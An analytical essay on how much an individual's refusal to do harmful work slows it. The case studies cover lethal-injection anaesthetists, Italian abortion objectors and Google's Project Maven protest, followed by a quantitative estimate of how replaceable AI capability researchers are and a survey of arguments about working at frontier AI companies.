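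California has executed nobody since, but the two anaesthetists' refusal is not the only reason. Other prisoners had brought similar lawsuits and could have continued them if Morales had died. Prison Legal News' *California’s Lethal Injection Protocol Invalidated for Failure to Comply with APA* describes a separate case in which a state court barred executions under a later version of the procedure because officials had not followed the rules for adopting regulations. In 2016 another state agency rejected a new single-drug procedure, and in 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom suspended executions. The Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's similar three-drug method in 2008, and other states went on executing people. The anaesthetists probably saved Morales's life for the time being and brought on an important hearing sooner, but their effect on the death penalty in general is much harder to establish.

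### Conscientious objection in Italy

Italy shows what can happen when most of a profession refuses the same task. A 1978 law allows abortion on broad grounds in the first 90 days of pregnancy and lets health workers refuse to take part for reasons of conscience. People disagree deeply about whether abortion is wrong, but the studies here measure only how objection affects access to it.

*The impact of gynecologists' conscientious objection on abortion access* (Autorino, Mattioli and Mencarini, 2020) reports that 71 per cent of Italian gynaecologists were registered as conscientious objectors to abortion in 2016. The share ranged from 18 per cent in the Aosta Valley to 97 per cent in Molise. Only 60 per cent of hospitals with the relevant wards offered abortions. By 2020 the national share of objectors had fallen to 64.6 per cent, according to Worldcrunch.

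Two features of the system make objectors harder to replace. Only gynaecologists may perform abortions, so a family doctor can't take over even when the patient needs only pills (*“To Be or Not to Be” a Conscientious Objector to Voluntary Abortion*). Objectors also keep their jobs, so unlike an engineer who resigns, they leave no vacancy to fill. The hospital has to ask willing colleagues to do more, create another post or bring in someone from elsewhere.

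The burden on those colleagues grows faster as refusal spreads. Suppose 100 gynaecologists would share 100 abortions a week equally if none objected. If 71 object, each of the other 29 performs about 3.4 a week, and one more objector raises this by less than 4 per cent. If 97 object, each of the other three performs about 33, and one more objector raises this by half. The actual workload in Molise was about nine a week, because demand was lower.

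Autorino and colleagues compared Italian regions between 2002 and 2016, allowing for differences in income, religious attendance and other influences. When the share of gynaecologists who objected to performing abortions was ten percentage points higher, the net outflow of women seeking abortions, as a percentage of abortions in the region, was about 2.1 points higher. Because some women may travel for better hospitals, the researchers also adjusted for how many left the region to give birth, which reduced the figure to 1.5 points. Records of about a million individual abortions showed the same pattern, even among women who travelled beyond the neighbouring provinces.

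These effects are small relative to the number of refusals. A rise from 66 to 76 per cent objecting would cut the number of willing gynaecologists by 29 per cent, yet the estimated outflow rises by only about two points. This suggests that the remaining doctors take on most of the work. Where they performed more abortions each, fewer women left the region. The association was stronger in poorer regions and was not statistically distinguishable from zero in regions with average incomes above €31,000 a year.

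The evidence on delays is more mixed. Where the share of gynaecologists who objected was ten percentage points higher, the share of women who waited over four weeks was 0.6 points higher. The share treated within two weeks was lower where more staff objected, but this result was statistically clear only for anaesthetists and other staff, not for gynaecologists.

Italy's national bioethics committee argued that conscientious objection to abortion and waiting times were unrelated. It noted that between 2006 and 2009 the share of gynaecologists who objected rose from 69.2 to 70.7 per cent, while the share of women treated within two weeks also rose, from 56.7 to 59.3 per cent. *The no correlation argument* points out that the figures moved in different directions in different regions. A small national change between two years is weak evidence, because better organisation could have shortened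 waits while objection lengthened them.

Koumantakis and Charrier (2026), in *Conscientious objection and voluntary abortion in Italy*, used figures from 1997 to 2022. In 13 of 21 regions, when non-objectors had more extra work, there were fewer prompt abortions and abortions took place later in pregnancy. Access was earlier in regions and years with more abortions by medication. Pills may therefore partly make up for scarce staff, though well-organised hospitals might also be quicker to adopt them.

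None of this shows that objection prevented any abortions. Autorino and colleagues had records only of women who had an abortion in Italy, so they could not count those who continued their pregnancies or went abroad. Some of the American studies they cite found that women who lived further from a provider had fewer abortions, while another found that the supply of providers affected where women had abortions but not whether they had them.

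The number of objectors is also an imperfect measure of conscience, because some gynaecologists may register as objectors to avoid worse career prospects or a job that consists almost entirely of abortions. Each new objector adds to the workload that drives others to object, a spiral like the one Glover described. Losing the last willing doctor can disrupt a service far more than losing one of 30. At one hospital, the only gynaecologist who did not object resigned, and activists quoted by Worldcrunch said that the service was still faltering more than six months later.

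### Google and Project Maven

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage using machine learning. Google supplied some of the technology and described the work as non-offensive. Supporters argued that better image analysis could help the military avoid killing civilians, but many Google employees thought the work would help drones kill people. In April 2018, the *New York Times* reported that more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. The number of signatures later reached about 4,000, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees had resigned.

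On 1 June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

A dozen resignations could not have left Google short of engineers, since its parent company employed about 85,000 people. The protest more likely worked by threatening Google's reputation, its staff's morale and its ability to recruit. It also reached managers who could end Google's part in the project, whereas an engineer who quietly asked for a transfer would have affected only her own team.

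The Defense Department soon found other suppliers. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril, a new defence company, had won work on Maven, and Business Insider reported that December that the data-analysis company Palantir had taken over from Google. In 2024 the department gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for a system built under the Maven name, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Changing suppliers may have delayed the project, but it later grew far larger than it had been when Google left.

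The protest had a longer effect on Google itself. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion military cloud-computing contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. It also lacked some required government certifications, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor. By December 2022 Google had accepted a share of the replacement contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

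In February 2025 Google dropped its promises about weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after making them. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Employees had won no contract or law that could enforce the pledge, so the pledge bound Google only while its managers wanted to keep it. Staff at other AI companies have since used similar tactics.

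### Substitutes, legal limits and publicity

All five cases involved many people with the necessary skills. They differed in how many of those people were willing and whether the law let anyone else do the work. The Star Wars office could choose among ten proposals for each grant, and the Defense Department could switch companies. But a prison guard in California could not replace an anaesthetist, and a family doctor in Italy can't replace a gynaecologist. A worker whose licence or signature the law requires may therefore be able to hold up a project that could easily continue without a more talented colleague.

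A refusal that relies on a legal requirement is most effective when officials can't easily change the rule and face a deadline. If Italy let family doctors prescribe abortion pills, each objecting gynaecologist would have less effect on access. If the court had given California six more months, the state might have found another doctor.

Publicity gave the physicists and the Google employees influence over people who could cancel a project, which let them achieve something even though others were ready to replace them. Rotblat had no such influence in 1944 because only a small circle knew why he had left. But publicity also makes the results harder to trace, since politicians and executives respond to many pressures at once. The anaesthetists' effect is easier to identify because the execution had a date, a deadline and a condition that nobody met.

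We can't infer how often refusal works from five well-known cases. Suppose 1,000 people refuse harmful jobs and ten of them stop the work. If journalists and historians write about all ten, but only 20 of the other 990, a third of the famous refusals will have succeeded, compared with one per cent of all refusals. Rotblat's refusal became famous even though it failed, but he might be forgotten if he had not later won a Nobel Prize.

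The record also leaves out refusals whose reasons stayed private. In *Retrospective*, his obituary of Rotblat, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds. But the explanation given when Rotblat left was false, and others could have left the same way without ever correcting it. Some scientists, including Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, declined to join at all. The most effective refusals may be the hardest to find, because if too few scientists agreed to work on a weapon for it to get started, there would be no cancelled project for historians to study.

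## How replaceable AI capability researchers are

AI capability work is research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful, as distinct from work meant to make them safer. Much of it happens at a few frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. The evidence is mixed on how easily these companies could replace someone who turned them down. They have offered fortunes to a few researchers, which suggests scarcity, but they have also multiplied their staff within a few years, so they seem able to find people. They are also giving more of the research to AI systems.

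### The size of the field and who fills the posts

In August 2026, about 20,900 people held research or advanced-engineering roles at ten leading companies, according to a count by the British firm Zeki Data. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the count left out managers, interns and non-technical staff, and may have missed people because it relied on public information. It probably includes many engineers who do little to make the leading models more capable. It may also include safety researchers, but they would hardly change the total. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

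Far fewer people could replace a leading researcher. Nolan describes those with the experience to train and improve frontier models as a relatively small group. AI companies' growth is some evidence that they can find staff for other roles. Zeki estimated that the number of researchers and engineers grew by about 97 per cent a year at OpenAI, 152 per cent at Anthropic and 27 per cent at Google DeepMind, which was much larger to begin with.

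Figures for total staff are less reliable. The recruitment guide *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026* puts Anthropic at between 3,000 and 5,000 people in May 2026, up from 240 in early 2023, and reports that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, warns that the two companies report staff numbers only sporadically.

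There seem to be no public figures on how many people apply for each research post. In July 2026, a reporter for The Information found a constant line of young AI PhDs at OpenAI's booth at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. This hints at a surplus of new researchers, but nobody knows how many of them OpenAI would have hired.

Job advertisements don't settle how replaceable researchers are either. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that research made up 12 per cent of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026 and 7 per cent of OpenAI's. Sales and related work was the largest category at both. They caution that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. Even ten hires from one advertisement could mean either that the company hires everyone above a threshold or that it can train only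 ten newcomers.

Departures from DeepMind give a better idea of how well a large company copes with losing people. In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind hired about two researchers or engineers for each one who left, down from about 12 in the spring of 2023. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Even the company with the most publicised losses was still growing.

Although Nolan also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in large language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, the number of these specialists would have risen. They made up 19.2 per cent of the people who left over twelve months and only 15.6 per cent of those who joined, but two people joined for each who left. For every 100 people who left, about 19 specialists would have left and 31 joined. Specialists would have become a smaller share of the staff, and the new ones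 may have been less experienced.

The most senior researchers DeepMind has lost are harder to replace. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Two of Jumper's colleagues on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, soon followed him. By August, 13 of the 29 people named on the main AlphaFold2 paper had left DeepMind. If a senior researcher gave up capability work and her colleagues followed, the field would lose more than one person's labour. The studies of star scientists suggest that her remaining collaborators might also achieve less, though newcomers might make up some of the loss.

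### What a nine-figure offer shows

In 2025, Meta offered some researchers at rival companies pay packages worth at least $100 million, according to the recruitment guide. The guide comes from a business that sells recruitment services, and most such offers are private, so the typical amount is uncertain. Still, no company would offer so much if it could hire equally good people for less.

That makes the recipients scarce, but we can't infer from it how much research would slow down if one of them refused. A company pays for what a researcher adds to its own profits, and some of that comes at the expense of its rivals. Her work might bring in $200 million from customers, $180 million of which would otherwise have gone to a competitor. The company could then afford to pay her $100 million, even though customers would have had an almost equally good product without her.

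Large computing budgets also turn small differences in skill into large differences in pay. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If a researcher could make all of it 0.25% more productive than the next-best candidate could, she would be worth about $100 million a year. Losing her would cost the company a lot of money, but the work would go on at nearly the same speed without her.

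The non-replacement share depends on how workers and employers respond to a change in pay, not on how high pay is, so it could differ greatly between two kinds of researcher who each earn $1 million a year.

### When the replacement comes from a rival

Many researchers who leave one frontier company join another. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's count, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* lists 27 moves between six companies from January 2025 to August 2026, 12 of them from OpenAI to Meta. The list includes only publicly reported moves, so it mostly shows what well-known people did.

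When a researcher moves to a rival company, the number of people in the industry stays the same. As with the weapons firms earlier, the effect of refusing a job depends on whether the vacancy chain ends with a company hiring someone from outside the industry, such as a new graduate or a university physicist, or giving up on filling the position.

Suppose a company with a vacancy hires from a rival six times in ten, hires from outside the industry three times in ten, and leaves the post unfilled one time in ten. A hire from a rival leaves that rival with a vacancy and the same odds, so only the other two outcomes end the chain. Outside hires are three times as common as unfilled posts, so one chain in four ends with an unfilled post. If companies hired from rivals nine times in ten and the remaining cases split in the same proportion, chains would be longer on average, but the share ending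 with an unfilled post would still be one quarter.

A longer chain can still delay the industry's work. Some senior researchers must take garden leave, a paid period after resigning when they can't join a competitor. FutureSearch, in a forecast of senior hiring at new AI laboratories, expects leave of six to twelve months to delay many of these hires. In the example, a vacancy leads to an average of 1.5 moves between rivals before the chain ends. If each move keeps a researcher idle for six months, the industry loses an average of nine months of work per vacancy, even when every post is eventually filled. Most new graduates can start much sooner, so a refusal by a junior engineer would cause less delay.

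As in weapons research, a refuser who joins a rival does little to slow the field. Someone who leaves to found an AI company may not reduce capability work either. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round. That money will presumably let him hire people away from other research.

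### How much one refusal slows research

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so losing one per cent of them doesn't necessarily slow research by one per cent. A simple model multiplies the two inputs:

research speed = k × Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

L is the amount of research labour, C is the computing power available for research, and k is a constant. The labour exponent, a, is roughly the percentage by which research speeds up when labour grows by one per cent. If a is 0.5, one per cent more researchers make research about half a per cent faster. The gain is less than one per cent because the newcomers share the existing computers. Likewise, when a researcher leaves, her colleagues can use her share of the computing power.

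For an illustration, take a field of 1,000 equally able researchers with a labour exponent of 0.5 and a non-replacement share of 0.3. One refusal has this effect:

1. Other people make up 70 per cent of the refuser's work, so the field loses 0.3 of a researcher, or 0.03 per cent of its labour.
2. Research slows by half of that percentage, or 0.015 per cent.
3. A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.015 per cent of them is about 1.3 hours.

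By the end of the year, the field is where it would otherwise have been 1.3 hours earlier. For a field of N researchers with a non-replacement share of s, the general formula is:

delay in hours per year ≈ 8,760 × a × s / N

All three inputs in the illustration are assumptions. If nobody replaced any of her work, the delay would be 4.4 hours. Changing only the number of researchers, from 1,000 to 20,900, would make the delay just under four minutes.

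The refusal delays the whole field by 1.3 hours. How much that matters depends on the kind of harm. If the field's products do harm continually, a slower field does somewhat less harm each year. If the harm will come from one dangerous system, the refusal postpones it by that long and gives everyone else the extra time to prepare, but doesn't prevent it.

The delay also shrinks each year in a growing field, because each person makes up a smaller share of it. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring grew by 23 per cent a year across the industry. If the number of researchers grew at that rate and nothing else changed, staying away for ten years would delay the field by about six hours in total instead of 13. Just over half of that delay would come from the first three years.

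### Ability, duplicated work and rivals

Researchers differ in ability. Suppose the refuser does as much work as ten average researchers, while her replacements are average. The earlier formula for differences in ability implies that the field loses 93 per cent of her work, or the work of 9.3 average researchers. With the other assumptions unchanged, research slows by about 0.46 per cent, or 40 hours a year. That is 30 times the delay from an average researcher's refusal, although she does only ten times as much work, because an average newcomer makes up so little of what she would have done.

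Few people are in that position, and a high salary doesn't prove that someone is. Part of a famous researcher's output depends on her staff and computers. If another good researcher could get most of the same results with the same staff and computers, the delay would be far less than 40 hours.

Duplicated work makes each refusal matter less. If three companies would independently find the same cheaper way to train a model, losing one team changes little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, account for this with a "parallelization penalty", an exponent of one or less on total research effort. If that exponent were 0.6, the 1.3 hours would fall to about 0.8. This adjustment is an average, though, and someone with an idea that nobody else is pursuing duplicates very little.

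The illustration also assumes that every discovery immediately reaches everyone in the field, but companies keep secrets. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that DeepMind had begun holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months. At the other extreme, the field might consist of four companies with 250 researchers each that share nothing. If one company lost 0.3 of a researcher, it would slow down by 5.3 hours a year and its rivals would not slow down at all. A refusal at the leading company would then delay the most advanced model by 5.3 hours, as long as no rival was close enough to overtake it. A refusal at the third-place company wouldn't delay the most advanced model at all.

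Ideas spread between most AI companies to some extent, because researchers publish some of their work, study rivals' products and take what they know with them when they change jobs. If a researcher's main contribution is an idea that would soon spread, her refusal slows the whole industry slightly. If she mostly makes one company's products run better, her refusal mainly affects that company's competitive position.

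### Whether computing power can take the place of researchers

The labour exponent can be estimated from how companies divide their research budgets. A company that wants the most research for its budget will hire until another dollar spent on researchers achieves as much as another dollar spent on computing. The labour exponent then equals the share of the budget spent on people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning and cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of one third would reduce the 1.3 hours to about 0.9.

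The share has probably fallen since then. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading companies were doubling or tripling. However, some of the computing serves customers, and researchers' pay has risen too.

Whether a researcher matters more or less as computing power grows depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing. This is the percentage by which companies increase their computing power per worker when labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to computing. If it is above one, the two are substitutes, and plentiful computing can do much of what researchers would have done. If it is below one, they are complements, and extra computers achieve little without people to use them.

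Suppose people and computers each account for half of research spending, and computing power then quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 2, the labour exponent falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, and the delay from one refusal falls from 1.3 hours a year to 0.9. If the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent rises to 0.8 and the delay to 2.1 hours.

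Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic method, they looked at how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Companies bought far more computing power per person as it became cheaper. On this measure the elasticity was 2.58, which makes researchers and computers strong substitutes.

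Whitfill and Wu then accounted for experiments on larger models needing more computing power. If a company has ten times as many chips but its models also need ten times as much computing, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. With this adjustment, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, an elasticity of zero means that adding researchers or experiments achieves nothing unless both increase.

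If researchers and computers can't substitute for each other, the effect of a refusal would depend on which was in short supply. If a company had too few researchers to use all its computers, losing one researcher would slow its work in proportion to her share of the labour. If researchers were already waiting for computers, losing a researcher would make no difference.

We can't determine from the data which estimate to believe. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had to guess many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and their staff numbers did not separate researchers from other employees. They also assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that only about a tenth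 of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but changes in the ratio over time could badly distort them.

Whitfill and Wu described their results as qualitatively similar in every check. But in one check, which calculated the price of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line between substitutes and complements. So even the evidence that computers can replace researchers depends on how one measures the price of computing.

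Later work has not resolved this. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also cites Whitfill and Wu, but its model deliberately leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold research back.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power different teams get, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers and the same computing power. An answer of about 41 per cent would imply a labour exponent of 0.5.

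### When AI systems do the research

Companies can now also give a refuser's work to an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. If agents and other workers together replaced 90 per cent of her work instead of 70 per cent, the non-replacement share would fall to 0.1 and the delay would fall from 1.3 hours to 26 minutes.

Automation can also have the opposite effect, because some tasks still need people and can delay the rest. In a team of ten, for example, each project might take one person a year, with 0.8 of a year spent writing the code and 0.2 spent choosing the experiment and checking the results.

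| | Projects a year with ten people | With nine people | Lost when one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| AI writes the code | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| AI writes the code, but the computers can handle only 30 projects | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Once AI writes all the code, each person can complete five projects a year instead of one. Losing one person from a team of ten still reduces its output by a tenth and delays its work by the same amount of time, but the team now loses five projects a year instead of one. If computing power limits the team's output before staffing does, the departure has no effect, because nine people can keep all the computers busy. If AI could also choose experiments and check results, the team would not need people at all.

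Anthropic reports that Claude now writes so much of the company's code that human review has become the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only until another part holds it back. Experienced engineers who can review code may therefore have become harder to replace, and those who mainly write it easier.

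In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, rating tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of the task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

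Anthropic produced these figures by rating its own work using internal messages and other records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and planned to let outside evaluators check its practices. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up research much if people still had to supervise each one or the tasks had to wait for computers.

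Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model that year supports this caution. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. This too is a company's judgement of its own product. The assessment is consistent with the 26 per cent figure if Claude can lead many separate tasks but can't do a researcher's whole job.

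AI may soon be able to do the remaining human tasks too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison, also self-reported, in which one of the company's models made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. One might expect deciding what to try next to be the last part of research that AI takes over. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the change as a shrinking share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so the remaining human ones can hold back all the others until AI can do them too.

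Agents also need computing power, which may leave less for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. If computing power is already scarce, this growth brings a company closer to the situation in the last row of the table, where one more person makes no difference.

### Whether research could speed itself up

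Better AI systems help to develop still better ones, and if this feedback became strong enough, progress would accelerate even if companies stopped adding people and computers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the industry is to that point by multiplying three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows by one per cent;
- how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable;
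- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve by one per cent.

Progress speeds itself up if the product of three quantities is greater than one. The first was set at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both seemed to be tripling each year, and the third at 6.5. The second is the proportional rise in research productivity from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. That rise would have to be at least 15 per cent for progress to speed itself up.

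They estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, so the gain was roughly 9 per cent a point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would mean only about 4 per cent a point. These figures are also self-reported.

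The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year rather than three times. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would roughly halve the threshold, to 7 per cent. The fourfold gain would then be enough for progress to speed itself up, but a twofold gain would not. Cunningham and colleagues say their calculation is very rough and expect the gain from each point to be rising.

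If progress did become self-sustaining, it would depend less on how many people joined the field afterwards, so a refusal would matter more before that point than after it. But an early delay would not necessarily get longer. If each advance depended only on the one before, a field that was 1.3 hours behind would reach every later stage 1.3 hours late. Those 1.3 hours would represent more progress, though, because the field would be advancing faster by then.

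Even without full automation, companies may eventually need far fewer people. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, described by The Decoder, people still set the direction, but companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. If only 100 researchers remained in the whole field and the other assumptions stayed the same, one refusal would delay research by about 13 hours a year instead of 1.3. But the non-replacement share would probably fall below 0.3, because thousands of people already have relevant experience and the companies would need only 100 who were willing. If any of the others could do the job equally well, one refusal would cause almost no delay.

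## What people who joined, refused or left AI companies argued and did

People who agree that advanced AI might kill everyone still disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. Jacob Coxon left the industry, announcing on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic and accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), but replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

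### Whether the work does harm

The main argument against joining is that most jobs at a frontier AI company help it build powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024), a review by the charity 80,000 Hours, calls this argument very powerful.

The review also explains how a careful company might do more good than harm by studying dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, warning governments about what it finds, and setting standards for its rivals. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", a set of commitments about managing the risks of more capable models, which seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year. Slowing down may also do harm, because if the world's stock of chips keeps growing while research lags, later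 progress could be faster and more dangerous. 80,000 Hours thought that avoiding jobs whose main effect is to speed up progress was a reasonable rule, but not decisive in every case.

One capability researcher at Anthropic has put odds on being wrong. He wrote in an online discussion that he does the work because he thinks it lowers the risk of human extinction overall, but that there is around a 25 per cent chance that it is a terrible mistake and immensely harmful. He thought the same work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world. His odds don't settle whether he should stay, because the sizes of the good and the harm matter too. If he does b units of good when he is right and h units of harm when he is wrong:

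expected effect = 0.75 × b − 0.25 × h

On average the job does harm if h is more than three times b.

Being replaceable doesn't change the sign of that result if it shrinks b and h by the same proportion. If other people would have done 70 per cent of his work, they would have caused 70 per cent of any harm from faster progress and 70 per cent of any good from Anthropic being ahead of less careful rivals. So he can't use his replaceability to reduce only the harm he counts, unless the harm and the good come from different parts of his work.

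### What each side says about replacement

80,000 Hours thought the large number of applicants to AI companies was a weak reason to believe that one worker's harm makes no difference. A job offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent. The charity thought that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and that common sense counts against doing harm yourself even if it would happen anyway.

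The point about salaries is the weakest of these, because a company may pay very high salaries for a small advantage over its rivals. The point about modelling can be met with Christiano's reply to Kuhn that ignorance is no reason to assume nobody would fill the post.

Some of the AI companies' firmest opponents concede more than 80,000 Hours does to the excuse that someone else would take the job. They advise engineers never to join, yet they accept that an engineer might advance capabilities no more than the person hired in her place. They add that nobody should want humanity's future to depend on her not being too good at her work. They dispute the claims that usually follow, that she would make the company safer and could do nothing better elsewhere. In their view, new staff have little power to change a company's direction, while AI policy badly needs technical people. Her decision then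 depends mostly on what else she could do, which is left out when she is compared only with whoever would fill the vacancy.

People who favour joining make a different claim about replacement. When Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that even safety researchers should stay away from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, a reader replied that someone less skilled and less interested in safety would take the job. The reader thought even capability jobs were probably worth taking, because another person would do the work about as well but wouldn't bring the same worries into the company. This argument is consistent, but it makes the whole benefit of taking a capability job depend on the worker's beliefs influencing her colleagues.

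Ellen thought it was a mistake to treat working at an AI company as one person's decision. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, a whole community might see a need to restrict the companies. Ellen would even prefer "less talented sketchy-looking people" to fill the posts. Less able replacements would slow the work, though they might also be less careful.

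80,000 Hours disagreed with Ellen, replying that working at these companies could be the best step for some of its readers, even in jobs outside safety. But it removed one advertisement Ellen had complained about, because the role looked more focused on capabilities than the original posting had suggested. In its review, 80,000 Hours now recommends avoiding most technical and business jobs at a frontier company unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leadership. It is more favourable to jobs in safety research, security and some kinds of policy.

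### The advice of eleven anonymous experts

By May 2023, 80,000 Hours had also asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the risks from AI should take jobs that advance its capabilities. It chose the people it thought best informed, and knew they held a range of views. Eleven answered, and its *Anonymous advice* prints their replies almost unedited. The table gives seven of the replies.

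| | Advice about capability work | View of one worker's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 5 | Never publish or advertise advances, and work only where you don't push the frontier | Gives no estimate, and objects on principle as well as because of the consequences |
| Expert 3 | Don't do it, or do it only in strict secrecy | The harm outweighs any influence gained inside |
| Expert 9 | Be very careful, and work on safety if possible | The best researchers account for much of all progress |
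| Expert 6 | Avoid work on the main bottlenecks unless it clearly helps alignment or has careful safeguards | Smaller when other people are doing similar work |
| Expert 1 | Usually take the job early in a career | A junior's training does more good than her work does harm |
| Expert 8 | Spread worried people across the whole field | One more person adds about 1/6,000 |
| Expert 10 | Take the job if it brings other benefits | Usually small and easy to outweigh |

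We can't infer from these replies how common each view was, because 80,000 Hours picked the people and half of them didn't answer. The replies are also anonymous, so readers can't check who had a financial interest in an AI company, which was one of Ellen's complaints. 80,000 Hours discloses in its review that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

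None of the eleven estimated how much of a refuser's work other people would do. Expert 8 came closest, arguing that billions of dollars already draw people into capability work, so a few more people would hardly speed it up. The figure of 1/6,000 is one person's share of the field, based on the number of authors who attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. It does not account for replacement. If others would have done 70 per cent of that person's work, he or she would add only 1/20,000.

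A small share of an enormous harm can still be large. Suppose capability research as a whole adds ten percentage points to the chance that AI kills all eight billion people, and that the risk rises in proportion to the number of researchers. One six-thousandth of the added expected deaths is about 130,000, and one twenty-thousandth is 40,000. Expert 8 relied partly on the fraction being small, but also thought that a worried person's influence on the field would probably do much more good than her labour did harm. Expert 8 and Expert 3 therefore disagreed mainly about influence, since Expert 3 thought that nothing gained inside a company could make up for hastening the disaster.

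Experts 8 and 9 may both be right about labour, because they had different people in mind. An average author at a large conference adds very little, but someone with a rare ability to improve frontier models may add a great deal. Expert 9 thought a very talented person who chose safety work over capabilities work had twice the impact, by slowing capabilities and speeding up safety. That is true only if nobody comparable takes the capabilities job and the person doesn't displace someone comparable from the safety job.

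Expert 3 added that refusing might matter beyond its effect on the number of researchers. If all the conscientious people refused capability work until there was a better plan for alignment, their absence might change the field's culture, and each one who joins weakens the message sent by refusing. Glover had said much the same about weapons scientists.

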